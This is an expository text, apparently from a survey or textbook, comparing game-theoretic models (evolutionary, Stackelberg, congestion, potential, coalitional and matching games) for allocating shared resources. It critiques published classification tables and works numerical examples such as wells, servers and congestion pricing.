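Slow convergence, one complaint about evolutionary models, can be serious or trivial depending on the problem. If a strategy earns a constant d more than its only rival, the logarithm of the ratio of its share to the rival's grows at rate d. The strategy therefore needs about 6.9/d units of time to spread from one user in a thousand to half the population. With d = 0.1, that is 69 units, which is just over a minute for phones if one unit is a second, but 69 years for farmers if one unit is a growing season.

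Faster adjustment can make the phones overshoot the equilibrium. Suppose all the phones in the network example compare speeds once per round and switch with a probability of k times the difference in payoff. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the gap from two thirds by 1 − 9k. With k = 0.05, the gap falls by 45 per cent per round. With k = 0.2, the phones overshoot every round, but the swings shrink. With k = 0.25, the swings grow. A designer can prevent this by letting only a few phones revise in each round, but that slows the adjustment again.

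The replicator equation can describe engineered devices even though they do not evolve, because it follows from copying or learning as well as from natural selection. *Game Theory for Multi-Access Edge Computing* (Moura and Hutchison, 2017), a survey of wireless research, describes evolutionary games in terms of organisms, heritable traits and natural selection, none of which applies to a phone. For the equation to apply, the devices must actually revise their choices by copying or learning. A phone that always joins the strongest signal does neither, so the equation cannot predict where a population of such phones will settle.

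Devices that do copy one another must also face similar conditions. A network that gives a fast connection to a phone beside a mast may serve a phone at the edge of town badly, so the first phone's speed is a poor guide for the second. The modeller then needs a separate population for each location, with phones comparing speeds only within their own population.

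## How the classes overlap and where classification tables mislead

Surveys often sort game models into a table that gives each class a fixed level of rationality, type of information and order of play. Sun and colleagues include such a table in their survey of vehicular networks, the radio links between cars and roadside equipment. Their entries for the six classes follow, where "static" means players move at the same time and "dynamic" means they move in sequence or repeatedly.

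| Class | Rationality | Information | Timing | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | Full | Incomplete | Dynamic | Backward induction |
| Potential | Full | Complete | Static | Nash equilibrium |
| Congestion | Full | Incomplete | Static | Nash equilibrium |
| Coalitional | Full | Both | Both | Shapley value, core |
| Matching | Full | Incomplete | Dynamic | Gale–Shapley algorithm |
| Evolutionary | Limited | Incomplete | Dynamic | Evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) |

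### Testing the labels

Sun and colleagues describe congestion games as a special case of potential games, yet give the two classes different information labels. Any finite game with an exact potential is also a congestion game, so the same game would have complete information under one name and incomplete information under the other. Neither label follows from the definitions. The players in a congestion game can be Rosenthal's drivers, who know every travel time, or two users who share radio channels and each know the value of only some of them.

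The information label for Stackelberg games conflicts with backward induction, the method in the last column, because a leader can use that method only if it knows the follower's payoffs. The textbook game therefore has complete information, and it has perfect information because the follower sees the leader's move.

These labels make more sense as a record of how one group of engineers has used the models. Sun and colleagues present the table as a taxonomy of models used in vehicular networks. Cars that pass on a motorway rarely know one another's data needs, so any class of model applied to them is likely to include private information. Someone who studied published electricity tariffs could fill in the same table differently and be equally right.

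The columns for rationality, information and timing also have problems. Most of these classes don't need "full" rationality. In a congestion or potential game, players can reach an equilibrium if each notices whether switching strategies would help. For coalitional games, Sun and colleagues tick every box for information and timing, which gives a modeller no guidance. The basic coalitional game has no moves, so it is neither static nor dynamic.

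The last column mixes solution concepts with methods for finding solutions. Backward induction finds a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the Gale–Shapley algorithm finds a stable matching. The difference matters when a market has several stable matchings, since the algorithm finds only one. (The survey's formula for the Shapley value also contains an error. It divides by n! once too often, which by itself would cut every share in a three-player game to a sixth of the correct amount.)

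Sun and colleagues also write that a Stackelberg equilibrium can be worse than a Nash equilibrium, but they don't say for whom. In the example of the two firms, the price is 12 minus their total output and neither firm has costs. The buyers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid.

| | Firms choose at the same time | One firm leads |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | 16 | 18 |
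| Follower's profit | 16 | 9 |
| Buyers' gain | 32 | 40.5 |
| Total | 64 | 67.5 |

The leader, the buyers and society as a whole gain, while the follower and the two firms taken together lose. A leader can do worse than in a Nash equilibrium if it has to commit to a single action, as in rock-paper-scissors, or if an indifferent follower breaks ties against it. The first condition is relevant here because the leader in Sun and colleagues' model chooses a single action.

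*Game theory models for communication between agents* (Farooqui and Niazi, 2017) has similar problems. It classifies games by how they are written down, and puts congestion games "beyond" payoff tables and game trees, among games that need a richer representation. But Rosenthal's two-driver congestion game fits in a two-by-two payoff table. The special notation for congestion games is useful because it is shorter. With 20 drivers and two roads, a full payoff table needs about 21 million numbers, while a list of each road's travel time at every level of traffic needs 40. Farooqui and Niazi also write that all players in a congestion game have the same strategies, which is not true of drivers with different destinations.

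Moura and Hutchison write that a Stackelberg leader observes the followers' strategies before announcing its own. In the standard model, the leader chooses first and has to predict how the followers will respond. If the followers committed to their choices first and the leader could see them, the followers would be the leaders.

### Identities, theorems and analogies

The well game is a potential game. With the profits in the table unchanged, it becomes a Stackelberg game if Ana bolts her pump while Ben watches, a coalitional game if the two can sign a contract, and an evolutionary game if many farmers copy one another. The six classes overlap because some describe payoffs and others describe commitment, enforcement or how players adjust.

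Garrido-Merchán proposes a test for claims that two models are "the same". The relation is an identity if the models differ only in name. It is an exact reduction if a theorem translates one into the other while preserving payoffs and solutions. It is an analogy, and may fail, if they merely look alike. He applies the test to games and models of machine learning, but it also helps sort the relations among the six classes.

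| Relation | Status | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A Stackelberg game is a game tree in which the leader moves first | Identity | The tree is infinite if the leader can commit to any mixture |
| The assignment game is a coalitional game | Identity | Players must be able to pay one another |
| An ESS is a Nash equilibrium | Follows from the definition | Many Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable |
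| A finite game with an exact potential is a congestion game | Theorem | May need a huge number of invented resources |
| The best commitment is a Nash equilibrium strategy | Theorem for two-player zero-sum games | Can fail in other games |
| Potential games with continuous populations are limits of finite ones | Theorem, proved by Sandholm | A small group may behave differently |
| Learning agents follow the replicator equation | Theorem for certain rules with small steps | Holds over a fixed period, not necessarily forever |
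| The proposing side in a matching market is like a Stackelberg leader | Analogy | A leader gains by choosing its move strategically, while a proposer with one place does best by being honest |

Conitzer asks whether a Stackelberg model is a different game or a different solution concept for the same game. He expects most game theorists to call it a different game when the leader commits to a single action, because the order of moves and the players' information have changed. He argues that commitment to a mixed strategy also deserves study as a solution concept.

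One of Conitzer's reasons is that Nash equilibrium and optimal commitment both extend maximin strategies beyond two-player zero-sum games, where all three coincide. A theorist who classes commitment as a different kind of game may see only Nash equilibrium as an extension. Conitzer also notes that researchers treat correlated equilibrium as a solution concept, although they could describe it as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which players receive signals. He recommends keeping both views, since the larger game may be the easiest way to justify expecting players to act as the solution requires.

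### Splitting a game into three parts

A game can also be close to a potential game without being one. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) makes this precise by drawing a game as a network. Each outcome is a point, and a line joins two outcomes if they differ only in one player's strategy. An arrow on each line shows which direction benefits that player, and by how much.

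They prove that every finite game is the sum of three parts. In the potential part, the arrows follow the changes in a single function. In the harmonic part, the arrows into and out of every outcome balance, so players who keep switching to gain move in cycles. The non-strategic part contains payoffs that depend only on what the other players do. A player cannot change these payoffs by switching, so they produce no arrows.

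In one of their examples, three drivers each choose one of two roads. Driver 1 loses 2 for each other driver on the same road. When drivers 2 and 3 share a road, driver 2 loses 1 and driver 3 gains 1. Driver 1's choice doesn't affect either of them. Leaving aside the non-strategic part, the effects of sharing a road split as follows.

| Pair on the same road | Full game | Potential part | Harmonic part |
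|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers 1 and 2 | 1 loses 2 | Each loses 1 | 1 loses 1, 2 gains 1 |
| Drivers 1 and 3 | 1 loses 2 | Each loses 1 | 1 loses 1, 3 gains 1 |
| Drivers 2 and 3 | 2 loses 1, 3 gains 1 | No effect | 2 loses 1, 3 gains 1 |

The potential part gives both drivers in a pair the average of their effects on each other, and the harmonic part contains the remainder, in which one driver avoids the other and the other follows. In the full road game, driver 3 follows driver 2 from road to road, so there is no pure equilibrium. When the two effects are equal, there is no remainder, which is why a game between radio transmitters that interfere with each other equally has a potential. If the interference is unequal, the transmitters may keep changing channels.

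Unlike a potential game, a harmonic game almost never has a pure equilibrium, but it always has an equilibrium in which every player chooses among all their strategies with equal probability. Rock-paper-scissors is an example.

The non-strategic part can determine how good the equilibria are. In Monderer and Shapley's prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 6 or 9 if the other cooperates, and 0 or 1 if the other defects. The averages of these pairs, 7.5 and 0.5, are the non-strategic part. Subtracting them leaves this game:

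| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1.5, −1.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Player defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each player gains exactly as much by defecting as before, but both now prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The dilemma came entirely from the non-strategic part. Candogan and colleagues show that changing this part can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-efficient outcomes.

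The decomposition also helps with games that are almost potential games. If no payoff differs by more than 0.1 from the corresponding payoff in a potential game, then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no player in the original game could gain more than 0.2 by switching strategies. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) turns this closeness into a score, which is 0 exactly when a game is harmonic, and uses it to study when the strategies of learning players converge.

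Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, uses a different decomposition to test whether a game has an exact potential. The decomposition splits the game into components, one for each set of players, and the payoffs in each component depend only on that set's choices. The game has an exact potential if and only if the players in each set all receive the same payoff in their component. In the well game, the component that depends on both farmers' choices gives them the same payoff, −1 if their settings match and 1 if they differ, so the game has an exact potential.

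### How the Shapley value produces a potential

Potential games and coalitional games both have something called a potential, and the Shapley value connects them. The two classes seem very different because potential games have no binding agreements and the basic coalitional game has no strategies.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, give every coalitional game a single number P, including the smaller games among some of its players. A player's contribution to P is its value with that player minus its value without. Hart and Mas-Colell require these contributions to add up to what the group is worth. If P is 0 for the empty group, this means that for every group S

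P(S) = [v(S) + Σ P(S without i)] / |S|,

where the sum runs over the members i of S. The formula builds P up from the smallest groups, so only one such function exists. Each player's contribution to it is their Shapley value.

In the energy community, the owner of the solar panels saves $12 a month by trading with either neighbour or with both. P is 0 for each household alone and for the two neighbours together. It is 12/2 = 6 for the owner and one neighbour, and (12 + 6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 8 for all three. The owner therefore contributes 8 − 0 = 8 and each neighbour contributes 8 − 6 = 2. These contributions are the households' Shapley values.

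*Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value, and games with externalities* interprets P as the expected total worth of the groups when players are divided at random. Suppose the households arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to start a new group or to join the group of any one household already there. All three form one group a third of the time, and the owner is with just one neighbour another third of the time. The households save $12 in each of these cases and nothing otherwise, so the average saving is again $8.

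Now suppose each household decides whether to join the community, and those that join receive their Shapley values. A household that joins gains exactly its contribution to P, so P is an exact potential for the joining game. Monderer and Shapley studied games of this kind, and Ui (2000) proved in *A Shapley value representation of potential games* that a game has an exact potential if and only if its payoffs are the Shapley values of a family of coalitional games, one for each outcome. Across this family, a group's worth can depend only on its own members' strategies.

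Dividing a site's value equally among the sensors watching it is an example. If two sensors watch a bridge worth 10, together they cover a value of 10, the same as either would alone. Each has a Shapley value of 5, which is the equal share, and P is (10 + 10 + 10)/2 = 15. Rosenthal's method also gives 15, by adding the payoff to a sensor watching alone, 10, to the payoff each sensor gets when two are watching, 5. If one sensor moves elsewhere, P for the other sensor alone stays the same, so the moving sensor's payoff changes by as much as P for the pair.

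An engineer can therefore use the Shapley value to set the payoffs of agents that never form a coalition or sign a contract.

### When resources have priorities

*A Unified Approach to Congestion Games and Two-Sided Markets* (Ackermann, Goldberg and colleagues, 2008) combines resources that are equally open to all users, such as roads, with those that select their users, such as hospitals choosing doctors. Its model lets each resource give some players priority over others. Each player picks a resource. Among those who pick the same one, the players with the highest priority share it, with a delay that depends on how many of them there are. The others get no access, which the model treats as an infinite delay.

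If every resource gives all players the same priority, the model is a congestion game. If every resource ranks the players without ties, it is a matching market in which players propose and each resource accepts the proposer it ranks highest. The stable matchings are then the pure Nash equilibria of the proposal game, where the resources are no longer players because their preferences are part of the rules.

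Suppose tasks a, b and c each choose a server. Server X takes 2 minutes per task it is running, and server Y takes 3.

| Priorities | Equilibrium | Delays (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any two tasks at X, the other at Y | 4 for each task at X, 3 at Y |
| X puts c first, with no other priorities | c at X, a and b at Y | 2 for c, 6 each for a and b |
| X ranks c, a, b and Y ranks a, b, c | c at X, a at Y | 2 for c, 3 for a, b shut out |

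The first row is an ordinary congestion game and the last is an ordinary matching market. The middle row is neither.

Ackermann and colleagues show that when each player chooses one resource, repeated improving moves will reach an equilibrium if each resource's delay function is the same for all the players it serves, even if resources rank the players differently. If delays also depend on the player, a pure equilibrium still exists, but improving moves may cycle. An algorithm can find an equilibrium for n players and m resources using on the order of mn³ switches. Whether improving moves converge therefore depends on how the players value the resources, as in ordinary matching markets.

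Unlike deferred acceptance, the model can handle a server that divides its speed among its tasks. But it assumes that only the number of tasks sharing a server matters, not which ones. A pure equilibrium may also not exist if players need several resources at once. In one example without a pure equilibrium, two players each need two out of three resources, and a player who cannot get a usable pair takes none.

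The infinite delay is reasonable if each player sends a steady stream of urgent jobs, since a lower-priority job might then never get its turn. A single urgent job would only delay the others for a while. Ackermann and colleagues left open how to model that case, and *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) models it with a finite delay for lower-priority players.

### A corrected table

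The table below gives the least reasoning each class requires and the usual assumptions of its basic version. The last column refers to games with finitely many players and strategies.

| Class | Minimum reasoning | Usual information | Timing | Enforcement | Solution concept | Does a solution always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | The leader predicts responses; the follower picks the best one | Complete; the follower sees the commitment | Leader first | The leader cannot go back on its commitment | Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | Yes, with one follower; under the weak tie-breaking rule, not always |
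| Congestion | Notice whether a switch lowers one's own cost | Complete, but players who adjust by trial need only their own costs | Simultaneous, or in turns when players adjust | None | Pure Nash equilibrium | Yes, if users add equal load and face the same costs; otherwise not always |
| Potential | Notice whether a switch raises one's own payoff | As for congestion games | As for congestion games | None | Pure Nash equilibrium | Yes |
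| Coalitional | Judge whether a group could do better alone | Everyone knows what each group is worth | None specified | Binding agreements | Core or Shapley value | Core: only if the game is balanced. Shapley value: yes |
| Matching | Rank possible partners | Agents know their own preferences; a clearing house collects rankings | None for stability; deferred acceptance runs in rounds | None against blocking pairs; a clearing house may make matches binding | Stable matching | Yes for two sides; not always with couples or a single group of roommates |
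| Evolutionary | None; inheritance or copying is enough | Own payoff, and perhaps one other player's | Repeated or continuous adjustment | None | ESS, or a stable state of the dynamics | ESS: not always with three or more strategies |

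## Choosing a model for an allocation problem

Solving the same problem under several models shows how much the choice of model matters.

### Two users and one shared resource

Two users draw q₁ and q₂ units from a shared resource, such as a well. Each unit is worth 12 − q₁ − q₂, so user 1's payoff is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). Two firms that face a price of 12 minus their total output have the same payoffs, but a larger total also benefits the firms' buyers, and the shared resource has no buyers.

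When the two users choose simultaneously, user 1's payoff changes at a rate of 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ as it draws more. This rate is zero at q₁ = 6 − q₂/2, which is user 1's best response. User 2's best response has the same form, so in equilibrium q = 6 − q/2, which gives q = 4. Each unit is then worth 4, and each user gets 16. With N users, the formula in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) gives each user a draw of 12/(N + 1) and a payoff of 144/(N + 1)². Ten users would get less than 12 in total, although they could get 36 by limiting their total draw to 6.

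If user 1 leads by committing first, it draws 6 and user 2 responds with 3, for payoffs of 18 and 9, as with the two firms. This outcome requires that user 1 cannot change its draw later, because once user 2 has settled on 3, user 1 could raise its payoff to 20.25 by cutting its draw to 4.5.

Under **an enforced agreement**, the users' joint payoff from a total draw of Q is Q(12 − Q), which peaks at 36 when Q = 6. As with the three fishing fleets, the core depends on what each user expects to happen if it leaves. If each expects simultaneous choice, any split of the 36 that gives each user at least 16 is in the core. If each believes it could leave and commit first, each demands at least 18, so only an equal split is in the core. *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms* (2012) gives the standard names for such assumptions. In the α- and β-cores, those who remain are assumed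 to do as much harm as they can to those who leave. In the γ-core they respond individually, and in the δ-core they form a single group. With two users, the γ- and δ-cores coincide because only one user remains.

**The potential.** The function

Φ = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

changes with q₁ at the same rate as user 1's payoff, and likewise for user 2, so it is an exact potential. Suppose neither user draws anything at first and they then take turns choosing best responses. User 1 draws 6, user 2 draws 3, user 1 cuts to 4.5, and user 2 rises to 3.75. Φ climbs from 0 to 36, 45, 47.25 and 47.8, and approaches its peak of 48 at 4 units each. At the joint optimum of 3 each, Φ is only 45. As Yildiz shows, this kind of game has an exact potential only if the value of a unit falls in a straight line.

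**Selection.** In a large population whose members meet in random pairs, a mutant that draws 6 against partners who draw 4 gets 12. The rest of the population averages 16, so the mutant dies out, and drawing 4 is evolutionarily stable. In a population of two, Schaffer's argument about rival firms applies, and both users end up drawing 6 and getting nothing. The reason lies in user 1's lead over user 2, which is

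(q₁ − q₂)(12 − q₁ − q₂) = (12q₁ − q₁²) − (12q₂ − q₂²).

User 1 controls only the first bracket, which is highest at 6 whatever user 2 does. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) shows that the same separation works in many two-player games, including one in which two users invest in a common pool.

| Model | Draws | Payoffs | Total payoff |
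|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice, or the peak of Φ | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| User 1 leads | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 | 27 |
| Enforced agreement | 6 in total | Depends on the split | 36 |
| Selection in a large population | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| Selection in a population of two | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

### Copying or responding

Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that any number of identical firms end up charging a price equal to their costs if they copy the most profitable firm and occasionally make mistakes. Schipper extended the result to common-pool resources in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2001). As long as a unit of the resource is still worth something, whoever draws the most earns the most, so the others copy the heaviest user.

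The result depends on whom users compare themselves with. If members of a large population copied the partner they had just met, a draw of 6 would look better than a draw of 4, because the user drawing 6 earns 12 while the partner drawing 4 earns 8. The standard replicator equation excludes such comparisons between partners. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes.

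In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) let firms switch between copying and best response based on each rule's average earnings. They prove that all firms eventually use the same rule, which can be either one. Suppose both users have long been copying, so each draws 6 and earns nothing. One of them tries a best response by mistake, cuts its draw to 3 and earns 9. The other now earns 18, but its long-run average is still close to 0, so best response looks like the better rule. If both adopt it, they move to 4 each. When mistakes about rules are much rarer than mistakes about quantities, in the long run either everyone uses best response and draws the Nash quantity, or everyone copies and draws the quantity at which a unit is worth nothing.

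### Testing the models in the laboratory

*From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) compared three of these predictions in one experiment. Pairs of students chose quantities over 1,200 four-second periods, changing partners every 400 periods. After each period they saw both players' quantities and profits, but never the payoff formula. If players copied whoever earned more, each was predicted to choose a quantity of 6 and earn a profit of 10. The corresponding figures were 3 and 40 for Nash equilibrium, and 0.1 and 69 for the joint optimum.

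| Periods | Median quantity | Median profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.74 |
| 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.45 |
| 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.11 |
| 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.53 |

Earlier experiments typically stopped after about 50 periods, when copying still looked like a good model of behavior. When play continued longer, quantities fell below the Nash level without settling there. The students never learned their best responses but began to match their partner's quantity, so anyone who raised output soon faced a rival who had done the same. In groups of three, the median quantity fell from 3.46 in the first 50 periods to 2.08 in the last 400, which was below the Nash quantity of 2.67 but far above the joint optimum of 0.1.

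In *Stackelberg beats cournot* (2001), Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann compared markets where players chose output simultaneously with markets where one player chose first. Simultaneous players stayed close to equilibrium when they met new opponents each time, but fixed pairs partly colluded. Total output was higher with a leader, whether or not the pairs were fixed. The higher output made the markets more efficient because buyers gained, but if users of a well drew more in total, they would only waste more water.

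Play with a leader also differed considerably from what theory predicts, which the experimenters attribute to people's dislike of earning less than their rival. A follower can punish a leader while losing much less than the leader does. In the shared-resource example, if the follower responds to a draw of 6 by drawing 4.5 instead of 3, the follower loses 2.25 and the leader loses 9.

The theory of copying is also sensitive to small differences in costs. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (2010), Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues proved that if firms' costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which all firms choose the same quantity will occur some of the time. However, Vega-Redondo's prediction still worked well in their experiments.

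These experiments suggest that a modeller should ask how long the users will interact and whether they will keep meeting the same people. Two users who can watch each other for long enough may restrain themselves without a contract.

### Three jobs and two servers

Suppose three jobs, a, b and c, each choose a server. Server A has a delay of n minutes when it runs n jobs, and server B has a delay of 2n minutes.

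| Jobs on A | Jobs on B | Delay on A | Delay on B | Total delay | Rosenthal's sum Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 18 | 12 |

In equilibrium, two jobs use A and one uses B. A job that left A would face a delay of 4, and one that left B would face a delay of 3. The congestion game has three such equilibria, because any of the jobs can be the one on B. So the model predicts the load on each server but not which job goes where.

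All three jobs have the same delay in equilibrium, so it makes no difference to them which one uses B. If A also charges a slightly lower fee than B, a saving worth half a minute to each job, the equilibrium loads stay the same, but every job would rather be one of the two on A.

A matching model can determine which jobs get those places. Suppose server A has two places and server B has one, and both rank the jobs in the order a, b, c. All three jobs propose to A, which keeps a and b, and c goes to B. This is the only stable matching. B takes whichever job A rejects, so the modeller doesn't need to collect B's ranking.

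The number of slots matters, however, because with three slots, A would take every job and each job would have a delay of 3. A designer can use the congestion model to set the number of slots and the matching model to fill them.

If the jobs' owners can sign a contract, they can also share the benefit of A's lower fee. The owners of a and b each save the equivalent of 30 seconds compared with c's owner. If each pays c's owner the equivalent of 10 seconds, all three gain equally.

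Rules of access can also determine whether sharing lasts. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Resource Allocation under Institutional Asymmetry* (Castaño-Yepes, Herrera and Parra-Domínguez, 2026) models two users with limited capacity who choose from a set of resources, where one user may have priority on a resource they both choose. Suppose a resource is worth 10 to a user who has it alone. Sharing wastes 1, and the users split the remaining 9 equally. Priority adds 7 to one user's payoff and subtracts 5 from the other's. Sharing then yields 11 in total, but the user without priority gets −0.5 and leaves. Without the priority rule, sharing yields 9, less than exclusive use, but each user gets 4.5 and stays if it has no better use for its capacity.

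### Questions for the modeller

A modeller can work through these questions in order. Several may point to different classes, in which case the problem may need a mixture.

1. Does one agent's use change what the resource is worth to others? If not, solve a separate optimisation problem for each agent.
2. Can a controller learn everything relevant and give orders that agents will follow? If so, optimise centrally. A game model becomes useful when agents can disobey or misreport what they need.
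3. Can anyone enforce an agreement? If so, start with a coalitional game and ask what a group that leaves would expect from the others.
4. Can one party commit before the others choose, and will they see it? If so, use a Stackelberg game. If that party could quietly change its plan later, treat the choices as simultaneous.
5. Do agents on both sides care whom they are paired with? If so, use a matching game, but check that the rankings don't change as places fill up.
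6. Does the cost of a resource depend only on how many agents use it? If so, use a congestion game. Treat a fleet with one owner as one player.
7. If not, does a single function track the gain of any agent who switches alone? If so, use a potential game. An engineer who programs the agents can choose their payoffs to make this true.
8. How do agents revise their choices? If they copy one another or learn from results, add an evolutionary model and specify whom they compare themselves with.
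9. What do agents not know, and will they meet again? Private information calls for types and a Bayesian equilibrium. Repeated meetings may allow cooperation that a one-off model rules out.

The questions about enforcement and commitment come early because these can change the outcome even when payoffs stay the same. In the shared-resource example, the total draw is 8 when agents choose simultaneously, 6 under an enforced agreement and 9 when one agent commits first. Questions 6 and 7 concern the form of the payoffs, which mainly affects how easily a modeller can find an equilibrium and whether agents will reach it on their own.

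| Allocation problem | Starting point | When to change the model |
|---|---|---|
| Placing patrols or inspections | Stackelberg | Attackers cannot learn the odds |
| Setting an electricity tariff | Stackelberg | The company can change the price after customers have acted |
| Choosing roads or servers | Congestion | Users impose different loads, or some have priority |
| Assigning radio channels | Potential, if interference is symmetric | Interference is unequal and devices ignore the harm they cause |
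| Directing sensors or drones to sites | Potential, with designed payoffs | A central controller can reach every device |
| Sharing the cost of a runway or the savings of an energy community | Coalitional | Nobody can enforce the contract |
| Assigning doctors to hospitals or pupils to schools | Matching | Couples apply together, or only one side's welfare counts |
| Phones that copy one another's choice of network | Evolutionary | There are only a few phones, or their conditions differ |
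| Drawing from a well or fishery | Simultaneous choice | Users can sign a binding agreement, or they meet repeatedly |

### Data, communication and computation

The models also differ in what they need. The table compares them for 20 jobs that each choose one of two servers.

| Model | Data | Communication | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, with an operator that sets fees | 40 delays, and how jobs value time against money | One announcement of the fees | Solve the jobs' game for each possible set of fees |
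| Congestion | 40 delays | Each job learns the delay it would face on each server | Place jobs one at a time on the server with the lower delay |
| Potential, without a formula for the payoffs | About 21 million payoffs | Each job learns whether a switch would help | Test about 50 million four-step cycles |
| Coalitional | The worth of 1,048,575 groups | The owners agree on a division | Estimate Shapley values from random joining orders |
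| Matching | A ranking from each job and server, and the number of slots | At most 40 proposals | Run deferred acceptance |
| Evolutionary | The delay at every split, and how jobs revise | Occasional comparisons between jobs | Follow one equation for the share on each server |

The congestion model needs so little data because it assumes the jobs are interchangeable. If some pairs of jobs slow each other down more than others do, the modeller needs more measurements. A coalitional model also needs little data when a formula gives each group's worth, as with the runway.

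Modeling a game as a sequence of moves can make even a small problem too large to handle. Moura and Hutchison warn that storing the history of such a game may take a lot of memory. If the 20 jobs choose servers in each of three rounds, there are more than a billion billion possible histories. A rule that depends only on current delays avoids storing them, but it cannot represent a job that punishes another for an earlier choice.

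### Pricing a congested resource

Pricing a congested network combines a Stackelberg game with a congestion game among the followers, so the modeller has to find the followers' equilibrium at each price before choosing the best price.

Suppose an operator charges the two users of the shared resource a fee of t per unit. User 1's payoff is then q₁(12 − t − q₁ − q₂), and each user draws (12 − t)/3 in equilibrium. The operator's revenue is 2t(12 − t)/3, which is highest at t = 6. A public operator maximising the combined payoff of users and operator would charge 3, because the users would then draw 6 in total, the amount that maximises that payoff.

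| | Fee | Total draw | Revenue | Users' payoff | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 0 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Public operator | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Profit-seeking operator | 6 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Profit-seeking operator, users act together | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 27 |

With the profit-seeking operator's fee, the combined payoff is the same as with no fee. The users go from drawing too much to drawing too little, and the operator receives most of the value.

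The last row adds a coalitional game among the followers. If the users can make a binding agreement, they draw (12 − t)/2 in total, and the operator's best fee is still 6. The agreement raises the users' payoff by 1 but lowers the operator's revenue by 6. When the resource was free, cooperation raised the total payoff by 4. Here it lowers the combined payoff of users and operator by 5, because the fee already makes the users draw too little.

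The result also changes with the number of users. With N identical users acting separately, the profit-seeking fee stays at 6, while the best public fee is 6 − 6/N. For 100 users the public fee is 5.94, so a profit-seeking operator keeps congestion close to the best level. The combined payoff is nearly 36, but the users keep only about 0.35 in total. A regulator concerned about waste might accept the fee of 6, but one concerned about the users would not.

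The operator also has to wait for users to adjust before it measures demand. If it raises the fee from 0 to 6 and the two users take turns choosing best responses, their total draw goes from 8 to 5, then 3.5, 4.25 and 3.88, before approaching 4. Measuring after the first response would overestimate the eventual total draw by a quarter, and measuring after the second would underestimate it by an eighth.
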